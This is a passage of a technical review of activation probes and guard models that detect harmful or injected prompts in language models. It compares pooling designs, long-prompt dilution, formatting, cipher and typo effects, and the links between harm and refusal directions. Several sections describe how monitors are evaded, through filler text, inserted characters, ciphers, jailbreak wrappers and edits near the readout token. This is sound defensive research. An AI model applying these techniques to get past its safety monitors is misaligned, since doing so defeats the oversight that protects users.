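Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe's dilution. Its miss rate on long attacks fell from 87.88% to 1.34%, though it then falsely flagged 1.17% of long benign prompts. So the attention formula can handle long prompts if the training data include them. The benefit was mostly confined to long prompts, as the miss rate fell only from 35.91% to 29.34% on multi-turn attacks and from 43.39% to 35.50% on adaptive attacks.

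The obstacle is that training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. If each token's activation has 4,096 numbers, as in Llama-3.1-8B, and each number takes two bytes, one layer's activations take up about 8 megabytes for a 1,000-token prompt and 7.4 gigabytes for a 900,000-token prompt. A full training set of such long prompts doesn't fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe, so software has to move activations in and out in small batches.

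Kramár and colleagues argue that a better architecture can replace long training data. As evidence, they report weighted test errors of 2.38% for the long-trained attention probe, 2.64% for the selected probe and 2.53% for a probe from AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly proposes and revises programs. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs, and the one they kept from the end of the search takes both the maximum and the minimum over tokens.

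The argument is somewhat weaker than it looks, because long prompts influenced the choice of both probe designs, even though neither probe was trained on them. AlphaEvolve received errors on long prompts as feedback during its search, and Kramár and colleagues picked the rolling-means probe after comparing designs on the test prompts, including long ones. Choosing a design this way still takes far fewer resources than training on long prompts, and a developer could do it with a few hundred long examples.

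Another way to reduce errors is a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the rest. With about 8% of prompts going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the selected probe's cascade had a lower weighted error than either monitor alone, although the error bars are wide. A cascade would do little for a probe that dilutes the signal in long prompts. A mean probe gives a long attack almost the same score as a long benign prompt, so most such attacks would be classified as clear negatives and never reach the language model. The language model can also miss long attacks, as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller version, did with 55.41% of them.

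### Streaming probes and salient tokens

A streaming probe scores a conversation while the model is still writing its answer, so the system can stop it partway. During training, the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* averages its scores over a window of the latest 16 tokens. Without this smoothing, a single token with a spuriously high score could flag the whole conversation. Training labels apply to whole conversations, and the training loss gives the most weight to the highest-scoring windows.

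He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, argue that this weighting still lets a few salient tokens dominate, so the probe learns to react to dangerous-sounding words. In one of their false alarms, a novelist asks whether "Neo-Ebola" is too obvious a name for a fictional disease. The training data in the earlier work already included many benign texts from the same field, so He and colleagues blame the pooling as well as the data.

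Their remedy has two parts. The first replaces the weighting with an average of the K highest windows, where K is 8:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

score = the mean of the 8 largest z̄_t

Here z_t is the probe's score for token t. The second part adds a penalty during training, on benign conversations only:

penalty = Σ_t p_t·(z̄_t − μ)² / Σ_t p_t, with p_t = σ(z̄_t / 2)

The function σ maps a number to the range 0 to 1, so windows with high scores count more, and μ is the average of the window scores with the same weights. The penalty is large when a few windows score much higher than the others. Harmful conversations are exempt because their evidence can appear in separate places, such as an opening request and a much later follow-up. When He and colleagues applied the penalty to all conversations, results in the chemical domain got worse. With Qwen3-8B, the log-scale area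 measure that covers low false-alarm rates fell from 76.22% to 74.69%.

On biological conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, that measure was 65.35% for the older sliding-window probe, 78.83% with the eight-window average, and 82.15% with the penalty as well. Ordinary AUC rose only from 97.40% to 98.21%, so the gain is concentrated at low false-alarm rates. In the chemical domain, the measure improved less, from 78.93% to 81.68%, which is about as much as it varied between repeated training runs.

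In the first part of the remedy, He and colleagues want several windows to support an alarm, but their formula lets those windows overlap. If one token scores 100 and the tokens around it score −1, all 16 windows that contain it score 5.3, so that token alone can supply the whole top eight. The remedy improved results in their tests, but the gain may come more from training, where each update now draws on a longer stretch of text, than from any requirement for separate evidence.

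Choosing K involves the same trade-off as choosing between a mean and a maximum. Performance improved as K went from 4 to 8 and dropped at 16, which He and colleagues attribute to weak windows diluting the informative ones. At test time they also smooth the window scores with a moving average. A slow average that gives the newest score a weight of 0.1 did best, and performance fell steadily as they raised the weight to 0.7.

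Salient words still make probes less accurate. He et al. wrote 448 harmless prompts around 64 terms for dangerous agents and toxins, in settings such as crossword clues and translations. Every probe did worse on these than on the ordinary tests, and so did a fine-tuned classifier. The new probe's AUC was 1.53 points higher than the older sliding-window probe's with Llama and 2.66 points higher with Qwen3. He et al. also found that performance still declines in long professional conversations full of technical terms. This is expected of a score that averages the eight highest-scoring windows, because a longer conversation has more windows to choose from.

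The comparison also includes the rolling-means design from the Gemini study. With Llama, it reached 93.41% on one biological test set, close to the new probe's 96.00%, but only 19.58% on another, where the new probe reached 68.29%. Good performance on Gemini's long coding prompts evidently doesn't guarantee good results on other material.

### Length effects in ordinary conversations

The Gemini study tests prompts below 10,000 tokens and prompts near a million, with none in between, and most conversations are at the lower end. Its jailbreak results give some evidence about the effect of length in shorter texts. The jailbreaks wrap the same requests as the short attacks. The mean probe missed 13.69% of the bare requests and 70.48% of the wrapped ones, while the attention probe's miss rate fell from 9.98% to 2.40%. If the wrappers had mainly hidden the harm from the model, both probes should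 have got worse. Dilution by the wrapper's tokens explains the difference more easily, though templates also change meaning and style, and the two probes learn different weights.

He and colleagues also tested probes on two domains, biological and chemical conversations that average about 3,000 tokens and general high-stakes examples that average about 300. The mean probe did well on some of the short sets, and with Llama it had the best score of all the probes on a set of medical dialogues, 98.41%. Against the chemistry, biology and physics questions in the longer domain, it scored 46.61%, while the new probe scored 81.19%. Dilution would produce this pattern, but the two domains also differ in subject and in how carefully experts defined the labels.

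The clearest measurements at chat length come from guard models, which are language models further trained to label text as safe or unsafe. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) placed short labelled examples inside neutral Wikipedia text and varied the total length. Across fifteen guard-model configurations, the average share of unsafe examples caught fell from 73.1% at 256 words to 60.8% at 1,024, 43.8% at 4,096 and 23.0% at 32,768. More than half of this drop occurred by 4,096 words, a length a user can reach by pasting in a long article.

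Length affects some models much more than others. Llama Guard 3, an open guard model from Meta, caught 66.14% of unsafe examples at 256 words and 37.73% at 1,024, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard fell only from 83.73% to 81.59%. Detection of safe text barely changed on average, so the extra errors on longer text are mostly missed harm, as with the mean and attention probes in the Gemini study.

Part of the mechanism in guard models may also apply to probes that read a single token. Chen and colleagues examined the last token of the input, where the guard model makes its decision. As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of that token's attention on the unsafe text fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 in the six models they examined. A single-position probe near the end of a prompt depends on the same kind of attention, so it could miss a short harmful request in a long prompt even though it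 does no pooling.

Two interventions support this account. When Chen and colleagues hid the filler and left only the unsafe text, detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they kept the same amount of random filler instead, it fell to 24.0%, so shortening the text helps only if the unsafe part is kept. Strengthening attention to the unsafe text in a small set of attention heads raised detection by only 1.5 to 6.4 points, depending on the strength, so attention in those heads is evidently only part of the problem.

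Chen and colleagues also tested length without dilution by filling the whole prompt with copies of the unsafe example. Detection still fell from 85.41% at 256 words to 67.50% at 32,768, compared with a fall from 76.04% to 25.10% with neutral filler. So dilution accounts for most of the loss and length alone for a smaller part. Chen and colleagues link the loss from length alone to effects such as context-window limits. Splitting the input into chunks and checking each one, with settings that depend on length, improved the average result of six guard models by 22%. A rolling window inside a probe does roughly the same thing with much less compute.

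*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) makes a similar separation at chat length, independently varying prompt length from 600 to 6,000 tokens and the share of harmful sentences from 5% to 50%. It asks language models to list the harmful sentences and reports consistent patterns across those ranges. These results also concern language models' answers, so the same design would have to be applied to a probe's scores to show how a probe behaves.

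## Markdown, code blocks and other formatting

Changing a prompt's format usually changes its length. Wrapping a question in JSON adds braces, quotation marks and field names, so a change in the probe's score could come from the number of added tokens or from their content. The most informative experiments on surface form keep length roughly constant, but most of them vary the wording of a request, and there is much less evidence about markdown and code blocks.

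### Layout, phrasing and vocabulary

Papers use "format", "structure" and "pattern" for several properties of a prompt that can be edited separately. Layout is the visual arrangement of the text, including headings, bullet points, tables, line breaks and the backtick fences that mark code blocks in markdown. Phrasing is the sentence pattern of the request, such as "How to ..." or "Write a tutorial on ...". Vocabulary is the choice of content words. The table shows one edit of each type to the prompt "How to make a bomb".

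| Edit | Result | Still harmful? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layout | the same words as a bullet point or inside a code fence | yes |
| Phrasing | "Give me the steps for making a bomb" | yes |
| Vocabulary | "How to make a bread" | no |

Layout and phrasing are nuisance variables because changing them doesn't change the request. Vocabulary is only partly a nuisance variable. Replacing "bomb" with "bread" removes the harm, so a probe that reacts to the word is often right. It is wrong when a dangerous word appears in a harmless request, such as a question about killing a Python process.

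A probe could use code fences, bullets and phrasing to score a prompt. Fences and bullets are tokens, so they enter a pooled score directly, and a single-position probe may read a closing fence if a code block ends the prompt. Phrasing also affects the activations, because the model should predict different text after a question than after a command. Whether the probe gives weight to these features depends on its training data. For a probe trained only on plain text, a code block is a distribution shift that affects the score arbitrarily, as a prompt of unfamiliar length does.

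### What ordinary benchmarks teach a probe

Wang and colleagues studied what probes learn from surface form in seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmful prompts came from seven public sets, including AdvBench, HarmBench and BeaverTailsEval. The benign prompts came from two sets of general instructions, Alpaca and Dolly, and two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and NaturalQuestions. No set contributed more than 500 prompts.

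The probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest margin between two classes, and it read the last token at the last layer. In the familiar-data test, Wang and colleagues paired one harmful set with one benign set at a time and held out 20% of the prompts. Accuracy was above 98% for every pair.

The word-counting baseline, naive Bayes, came close to the probe, with 84% to 100% accuracy. Layout probably contributed nothing to that result, because the counting tool ignores punctuation by default. The comparison shows that the benchmark is easy, but it doesn't show that the probe uses the same words, since two classifiers can reach the same accuracy using different features.

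Wang and colleagues trained the probe on Alpaca plus either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then tested it on datasets it hadn't seen. Across the seven models, it caught between 0% and 30.5% of HarmBench prompts and between 0.4% and 43.4% of AdvBench prompts. Results were similar when the probe read a middle layer and when the models had no instruction tuning.

With Llama-3.1-70B and ForbiddenQuestions, the probe was 99.4% accurate on familiar data. On new data, it flagged 0.4% of the harmful AdvBench prompts and 5.4% of the harmless Dolly prompts. Because it flagged harmless prompts about 13 times as often as harmful ones, it must have used a cue that pointed the wrong way, plausibly phrasing. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench consist mostly of commands, and Dolly has many questions. A probe that learned to treat questions as harmful and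 commands as harmless would make these errors, although Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### Harmless prompts with harmful phrasing

To test the effect of phrasing, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in the harmful prompts with harmless content. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They instructed it to keep the sentence structure and length the same, and to choose replacements that sound or look like the original words. They trained the probes on the original harmful prompts plus Alpaca or Dolly, then tested them on the rewritten versions.

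The probes were at least 98.6% accurate on the original prompts, but they flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions as harmful across 24 combinations of model and datasets.

The paper is confusing on this point. Its description of the set-up implies that a probe that detects harm should do worse on the rewritten prompts, which makes sense only if those prompts still count as harmful. Low accuracy would then be evidence in the probes' favor. But the paper later describes the errors as benign content mistaken for malicious content, and the next experiment makes sense only on that reading.

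In that experiment, GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions, keeping their meaning but changing the instructional phrases and sentence structure. The table gives the accuracies as false-alarm rates for probes trained with Alpaca as the benign set.

| Model | Source of the prompts | Flagged with the original phrasing | Flagged after paraphrasing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4b | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
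| Gemma-3-4b | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The rewriting removes the harmful words but keeps the phrasing and length. If the probes relied mainly on harmful words or meaning, the harmless versions would have scored low, so the false alarms must come mostly from something the rewriting kept. That could be length, because a probe that had learned to treat prompts of this length as harmful would also have flagged the harmless versions.

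The paraphrasing step separates phrasing from the other factors, but its instructions didn't fix the length. The paraphrases may have been longer, which could account for some of the recovery. Length is unlikely to explain most of it, because Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench all consist largely of short requests and so differ little in length. A language model generated Alpaca's instructions, so GPT-4o's freer paraphrases may also resemble Alpaca in ways unrelated to phrasing, which could contribute to the recovery.

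Wang and colleagues describe the instructional pattern as "structural formatting and phrasing", but they did not ask for changes to markdown, line breaks or code in either rewriting step. Their result is therefore evidence about phrasing and provides little evidence about layout.

The study also reports no test on paraphrased harmful prompts, only on paraphrased harmless ones. A probe that depends on phrasing should miss paraphrased harmful prompts. The failures on AdvBench and HarmBench suggest that it would, but those sets differ from the training data in more than phrasing.

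### Is the benign training data to blame?

This test is arguably unfair to the probes, because none of the benign sets contains many harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones, so phrasing was a valid cue in training. Replacing Alpaca with Dolly barely changed the false alarm rate on rewritten prompts (63.5% to 92% with Alpaca, 63% to 86.5% with Dolly), but Dolly is also a set of general instructions with few such requests.

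A fairer test uses harmless prompts that match the harmful ones in topic and phrasing. Schwarz (2026) built 450 such pairs for *The Entanglement Wall*. In each pair, one prompt asks for something harmful and the other asks for legitimate work on the same subject, such as analysing malware instead of deploying it. Language models wrote the candidates, and Schwarz reviewed every pair by hand.

Schwarz built one probe for each of five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using the usual contrast of AdvBench with Alpaca. Like Pace and colleagues, Schwarz used the difference between the two classes' averages as the weights, after taking the entry-by-entry maximum of the activations over each prompt's first 64 tokens. Schwarz set the threshold to catch 95% of a separate sample of AdvBench prompts.

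The probes' AUC was 0.996 to 0.999 on AdvBench prompts and the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions from XSTest. It fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs. At the unchanged threshold, the probes caught 94.3% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 68.6% to 98.6% of the harmless ones, including 69 of 70 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Within a pair, the probes scored the harmful request higher 83% to 93% of the time, but the scores of different pairs overlapped so much that no single threshold worked well. When Schwarz chose the threshold on some pairs and tested it on others, the miss rate and false-alarm rate still averaged 23% to 33%. Other classifiers trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, including logistic regression, made the opposite error. They flagged at most 21.4% of the harmless twins but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests.

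Two classifiers that used only counts of words or short character sequences scored 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad test but 0.535 and 0.567 on the pairs, close to guessing. So words alone are enough to score well on the usual benchmark, as Wang and colleagues also found, but activations retain some information about harm that word counts miss.

Schwarz's probes flagged at most 1.2% of the XSTest prompts, compared with 40% to 80% for Wang and colleagues' probes, so dangerous words evidently don't trigger every probe. The two designs differ in classifier, layer and pooling. Phrasing may also matter, because XSTest prompts are mostly questions, while the AdvBench prompts used to train Schwarz's probes are mostly commands.

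### Remedies through data and prompts

Filling the gap in the benign data helps, as expected if the gap causes the problem. Schwarz trained classifiers on matched pairs for three of the models and got an AUC of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs. Classifiers trained on the 70 pairs reached 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets of pairs without retraining. Similarly, Kale and Vishwanath found that adding look-alike notices to the benign examples for injection probes removed most of the false alarms on look-alikes.

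The improved probes may not be detecting harm. A classifier that counted words also reached 0.955 on the 70 pairs after training on matched pairs, so the two halves of a pair still differ in vocabulary. An automated judge rated the halves as sharing a topic in 92.9% of cases, but as having a similar request pattern in only 72.1%. A probe could learn the remaining differences, as it learned the old ones.

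Training on a broader set of requests without matched pairs helped less. Schwarz also fitted probes on 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories of request. These probes caught 87.1% to 97.1% of the harmful requests in the 70 pairs and flagged 12.9% to 25.7% of the harmless ones. On the other sets of pairs, they caught 56.2% to 90.7% of the harmful requests. The gain can't be attributed to the variety of the data alone, because these probes also used a different pooling method and the models' chat templates.

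A simpler remedy is to leave the training prompts unchanged and have the model judge the request before the probe reads it. Wang and colleagues found that three of the models classified Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench prompts with 96.5% to 100% accuracy when asked directly. So the models can recognise harm that the probes miss, at least on these four sets. The test didn't include the harmless rewrites or XSTest, where the probes failed.

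David and Fomin append such a question to the user's message and read the probe at the end of the question. In their leave-one-dataset-out tests with Llama-3.1-8B, asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign raised the average AUC by 3.8 points. Asking it to classify the input as A or B, without explaining the letters, raised it by 3.6 points, and appending an off-topic sentence lowered it by 0.1. The gain therefore can't come from putting attack-related words next to the readout position, which answers part of Wang and colleagues' criticism. It doesn't answer the part about phrasing, because the appended question is itself an instructional pattern, and David and Fomin don't claim that the probe detects harm as such.

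Appended text can also hurt a probe's performance, depending on its wording. A neutral reminder to read the message carefully helped on two datasets but lowered the AUC on Mosscap, the password-extraction set, from 83 to 63. Among arbitrary criteria, asking about grammar raised Llama's average AUC by 2.0 points, while asking about length lowered it by 1.6. Gains on Qwen were small whatever the wording, probably because its probe's AUC was already close to the maximum.

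### Code

The most direct evidence on code comes from Kramár and colleagues, whose probes falsely flagged only 0.1% to 1.9% of 33,132 short coding prompts. The threshold came from prompts without any code. The benign training data did include coding traffic, but from a different Google product.

The probes flagged harmless security questions, such as requests to explain a past breach or review code for vulnerabilities, far more often than coding prompts, with rates between 4.7% and 17.5%. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of the coding prompts and 6.7% of the security questions. The 6.7% figure is much less precise because it probably represents 10 of only 149 questions. Nearly all the published rates for this set are multiples of 1/149. Still, every probe flagged security questions more often, which suggests that these probes react much more to the subject of a request than to the presence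 of code.

Code may have caused so few false alarms because the benign training data included coding traffic. The study doesn't include a probe trained without that traffic, so it can't show how much the coding examples helped. It also doesn't measure the effect of a code fence, because the coding prompts differ from chat prompts in subject and vocabulary as well as layout. An experiment on layout would present the same harmful and harmless requests as plain text, as a list, in a code block and as JSON. Such controlled tests are rare for harmfulness probes, and the 2×2 design that crosses format with label is the exception.

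### Inserted characters and markup

Schwarz ran something closer to a layout experiment, inserting spaces or underscores into 151 pairs of requests. With Qwen 2.5 32B, the probe's AUC fell from 0.824 to 0.732 with spaces and to 0.721 with underscores. A control that added function words left the AUC at 0.821. The model still picked the harmful request in a pair about 98% of the time when asked.

Among the pairs that the model judged correctly throughout and whose harmful request had triggered the probe, the spaces pushed 37% of the harmful requests below the threshold, and the underscores did so for 33%. An attacker couldn't rely on this because the trick is conspicuous and simple preprocessing would undo it.

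The result may have more to do with length than layout. The probe reads only the first 64 tokens, and the inserted characters pushed every request past that limit, so the probe scored part of the text while the model judged all of it. The loss met Schwarz's criterion for a material drop with last-token pooling, but not with mean or max pooling. The last token the probe reads in a truncated request is probably mid-sentence.

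Clearer measurements of markup's effect come from prompt-injection detectors. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested them on software README files, which are full of HTML tables, badges and links. Stripping the markup lowered the false-alarm rate of PIGuard from 24.6% to 5.6% and that of ProtectAI v2 from 9.8% to 4.2%. On YAML data, removing the field names lowered PIGuard's false-alarm rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate stayed at about 74%.

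These two detectors are classifiers that read the text itself, so the figures show that markup can raise a safety classifier's scores, but not how much it raises a probe's. Stripping markup also shortens the text, and the tests don't separate the two effects.

The improvement mostly disappears at a stricter threshold. With the field names removed, PIGuard caught 3.0% of the injections at a 1% false-alarm rate, and ProtectAI v2 caught 13.2%. So a drop in false alarms after stripping markup does not show that the detector works, because its scores may only have moved relative to the default threshold.

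Stripping formatting is also less convenient for a probe than for a separate text classifier. The classifier can process a cleaned copy of the prompt, but the probe uses activations from the model's own pass over the original. Scoring a cleaned copy would require running the model a second time, which would remove the probe's main advantage. It takes less compute to add harmless prompts with markup, tables and code to the training data, as Kramár and colleagues did with coding traffic.

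### Encoded text

Ciphers are an extreme change of format because they hide the words but leave the request intact for any reader who can decode it. He et al. tested probes on five ciphers that replace, reorder or number the characters of a text. Fine-tuning the model to read the ciphers, without retraining the probe, sharply improved detection and raised AUC to 98.85%. This suggests that the probes had failed earlier largely because the model couldn't read the text, so its activations held little of the meaning.

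*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) studies attackers who use a provider's fine-tuning service to teach a model a cipher and then exchange harmful messages in it. A probe trained only on plain text had limited success on ciphers it hadn't seen, and accuracy rose as the training set included more cipher families.

The two results are in some tension, since He and colleagues' probe needed no cipher examples. The probes, ciphers and fine-tuning all differ between the studies, and any of these differences could explain the discrepancy. In both studies, though, a probe can only use what the model has decoded, so adding encoded examples to its training set would do little if the model can't decode them. This limit hardly applies to markdown, JSON and common programming languages, which the models read well, so varied training data should help more there than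 it does for ciphers.

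## Where the probe reads and where the request sits in the chat template

A probe can miss a harmful request even when the model has encoded its harmfulness, because the activation the probe reads may contain little of that information. For a single-position probe, the choice of token affects what the score measures and how much a small edit to the prompt can change it. Even with a fixed readout position, the score depends on the text around the request, such as a system prompt, earlier turns or a pasted document.

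### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao and colleagues gave three chat models harmful requests from AdvBench, once with the normal template and once without the post-instruction tokens, which are the template tokens that follow the user's message. Without those tokens, refusals fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2 7B, from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2 7B and from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama 3 8B. Part of the decision to refuse therefore seems to form only while the model processes the last few tokens. But removing them also departs from the format used in chat training, which could weaken refusals by itself.

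Their next experiment looked for harmfulness and refusal in the activations. Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a direction that separates these two groups could stand for either property. To tell the properties apart, Zhao and colleagues used the exceptions. At each layer, they averaged the activations of refused harmful prompts (μ_r) and of answered harmless prompts (μ_a), and gave every other prompt the score

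s = cos(h, μ_r) − cos(h, μ_a)

The term cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A positive s means the activation h lies closer to the refused harmful prompts. At the last instruction token, harmful prompts that the model answered mostly scored above zero, and harmless prompts that it refused mostly scored below zero, so the score followed harm. At the last template token the signs reversed, so the score followed refusal.

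To test for causation, Zhao and colleagues added either a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction to the activations of harmless prompts. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average activations of harmful and harmless prompts at the last instruction token. The refusal direction is the difference between the average activations of refused and answered prompts at the last template token. Llama 3 refused up to 94% of harmless prompts with the harmfulness direction added and up to 100% with the refusal direction added. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. Since both directions can cause refusals, this test doesn't distinguish them.

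A second test separates judging harm from refusing. It appends a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and the model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if not. A judgment of harm therefore leads to agreement instead of refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests made the model answer "No". The harmfulness results are strong evidence that the direction affects the model's judgment of harm, because a vector that merely triggered refusals would have had the opposite effect. The refusal results are weaker evidence, because any vector that makes "No" more likely would leave the answer at "No", whatever the model's judgment.

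### What a probe measures at each position

Zhao and colleagues turned the instruction-token score into a probe called Latent Guard, which flags a prompt if the average of s over all layers is positive. It needs only 200 labelled prompts. On persuasively worded harmful prompts that the models had failed to refuse, it caught 41.6% for Llama 2, 65.0% for Llama 3 and 75.0% for Qwen2. Llama Guard 3 caught 0%, 6.8% and 17.8% of the same prompts. Fine-tuning the models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests barely changed the instruction-token score. These results suggest that a probe at this position could catch harmful requests that the model wrongly agrees to answer.

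Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested that idea on 15 open models. They first checked whether a probe's score follows the request or the particular model's decision. For two models A and B, they took the prompts that one refuses and the other answers, and computed

Π = π_A + π_B − 1

where π_A is the probability that A's probe scores a prompt A refused above one A answered, and π_B is the same for B. If both probes simply measured how objectionable each prompt is, they would rank the prompts identically, and a π_A of 0.7 would force π_B to be 0.3, so Π would be 0. If each probe followed its own model, both values could be 0.7, and Π would be 0.4.

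Latent Guard's median Π was 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last template token. For comparison, the model's probability of starting its reply with a refusal had a Π of 0.45. So the separation that Zhao and colleagues found in three models holds fairly well across 15 models, although the test can't rule out a shared tendency to refuse.

Separating harm from refusal did not make the probe a good detector. Mishra and colleagues compared monitors on 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, collected or written so that the wording suggested the wrong class. They set each monitor's threshold to flag as many harmless prompts as the model refused, a median of 4.5%. The table gives medians over the 15 models.

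| Monitor | What it reads | Harmful prompts caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own refusal | its reply | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard | last instruction token | 23% |
| Latent Guard | last template token | 43.9% |
| Linear probe, 2,000 examples per class | last instruction token | 31.5% |
| Word-count classifier, same examples | text | 23.9% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier, same examples | text | 32.7% |
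| Llama Guard 3 | text | 39.5% |

Probing at the template token gives better detection, but apparently because the probe picks up the model's decision to refuse even when the reply shows it less clearly. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a fixed list. They audited 135 replies to harmful prompts that this rule counted as answers, and only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases. Much of the probe's apparent advantage therefore comes from refusals that the phrase list missed.

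Training data also affect what a probe measures at a given position. At the template token, a linear probe trained on 100 examples per class caught 8.2 points more harmful prompts than the refusal did. With 2,000 examples per class labelled only for harm, it caught 2.5 points fewer, and its Π fell from 0.25 to 0.12. The larger training set moved the probe away from the refusal decision, the source of its earlier advantage. Layer depth matters too, since in roughly the first 40% of layers the template token was as independent of the model's decision as the instruction token.

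The results also conflict with the earlier comparison, since Llama Guard 3 beat Latent Guard in every model. Zhao and colleagues had measured accuracy separately on each kind of prompt at a threshold of zero, and used only jailbreaks that had already succeeded against the model. The later study matches the monitors' false-alarm rates, so it is a better guide to how they would compare in use. It does find one advantage for activations, on persuasively framed prompts, where the instruction-token probe trained on 2,000 examples per class had an AUC 11 points higher than the sentence-embedding classifier.

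A probe's weights fit the activations of the token it was trained on, so it may not work at a different position. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions, which come from different tokens, have a cosine similarity of about 0.1. If a jailbreak moves an activation a distance d against the refusal direction, the score of a probe with unit-length weights along that direction falls by d, while the score of one along the harmfulness direction falls by only about 0.1d. A probe moved from one token to the other would measure something different from what its developer intended, and its threshold probably wouldn't fit either.

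Both positions have nuisance variables. The user chooses the last instruction token, which may be a question mark, a closing code fence or a misspelled word. The template tokens are always the same, but their activations reflect whether the model is about to answer or refuse, so a jailbreak that changes this also lowers the probe's score. Zhao and colleagues found that prompts cluster by harm most clearly at the last instruction token, so a probe at the end-of-turn marker may already read a mixture of harmfulness and refusal.

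### Typos near the readout token

David and colleagues measured how far a typo's effect on activations spreads through a prompt by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard in 100 ordinary prompts. At the misspelled token, the activation's direction changed by 43 to 56 degrees on average in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, while its norm hardly changed. About 10 tokens later, the effect had fallen below 15% of its original size. It fell at about the same rate wherever the typo was in the prompt.

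The angle limits how much a linear probe's score can change. If an activation of length R turns by an angle θ without changing length, the score changes by at most

‖w‖ · 2R · sin(θ/2)

where ‖w‖ is the length of the probe's weight vector. A turn of 4.7 degrees moves the activation by 0.08R and a turn of 26.4 degrees by 0.46R. The score may change much less if the movement is perpendicular to w. The table shows how far single edits turned the activation at the end-of-turn marker of Llama-3.1-8B.

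| Edit | Tokens before the readout | Turn at the readout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing space | 10 | 3.4° |
| Neighbouring key | 10 | 4.7° |
| Question mark changed to a period | 1 | 7.9° |
| Question mark changed to a slash | 1 | 26.4° |
| Two unrelated prompts, for comparison | | 34.6° |

Replacing a question mark with a slash therefore moves the readout most of the way to that of an unrelated prompt. Short prompts are especially vulnerable because a typo in them can't be far from the end. When David and colleagues asked for the capital of "Crance", the readout rotated by 44.2 degrees, although the model still answered Paris.

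Small edits near the end of each prompt, such as a mistyped letter in the last word, a misplaced capital and a different final punctuation mark, together cut the linear probe's detection rate at 1% false alarms from 97.4% to 85.4%. Most scores hardly changed, but 5% of the malicious prompts lost 0.49 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. A small neural network at the same position lost 12.5 points, about as much as the linear probe, so greater capacity didn't help.

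Reading more tokens did. The table shows how much detection at a 1% false alarm rate changed for five probes, after the edits near the end and after a typo in every second word.

| Probe | Tokens it reads | Edits near the end | Typo in every second word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | end-of-turn marker | −12.0 points | −6.9 points |
| Linear on an average | last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Neural network, averaged | whole user turn | −0.3 | −16.8 |
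| Attention | whole user turn | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| MultiMax | whole user turn | −0.5 | −3.9 |

Averaging over the whole prompt dilutes a few bad tokens at the end, but not bad tokens spread throughout it. Attention and maximum pooling can still use the intact words. The attention probe did well here but failed on long prompts in the Gemini study, so a pooling method that works on prompts with typos may still fail on longer ones.

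The losses from typos in every second word aren't entirely due to the probe, because typos that heavy also change how the model handles a request, even if a human reader would understand it the same way. A language model judged that light edits usually left the answers equivalent, but heavy typos did so in only 50% to 76% of cases. Heavy typos also made Llama switch from refusing to complying on 20% of the harmful requests in that test.

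David and colleagues tried two remedies that keep the single-position probe. Training on prompts with random typos raised detection on the edited prompts from 85.4% to 93.8%. Appending a fixed suffix of about 30 tokens after the user's message, retraining the probe and reading it at the end of the suffix raised detection to 98.65%. With the suffix, detection on unedited prompts was 99.26%, so the edits lowered it by only 0.6 points, compared with 12.0 for the original probe. The suffix doesn't affect the reply, because the system discards its activations after the probe reads them and generates from the original prompt. For a single request, the suffix added less than 4 milliseconds.

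The suffix works because it moves the readout away from the user's last few tokens and because the same words always precede the readout. Its protection against typos is clear only on familiar data, where it repairs nearly all the damage. On seven left-out datasets, the suffix raised detection from 38.9% to 47.2%, but typos then lowered detection by 4.5 points with the suffix and 3.5 points without it. Detection was low to begin with and had less room to fall, so these figures are not evidence that the suffix makes the effect of typos worse.

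### What the appended text should ask

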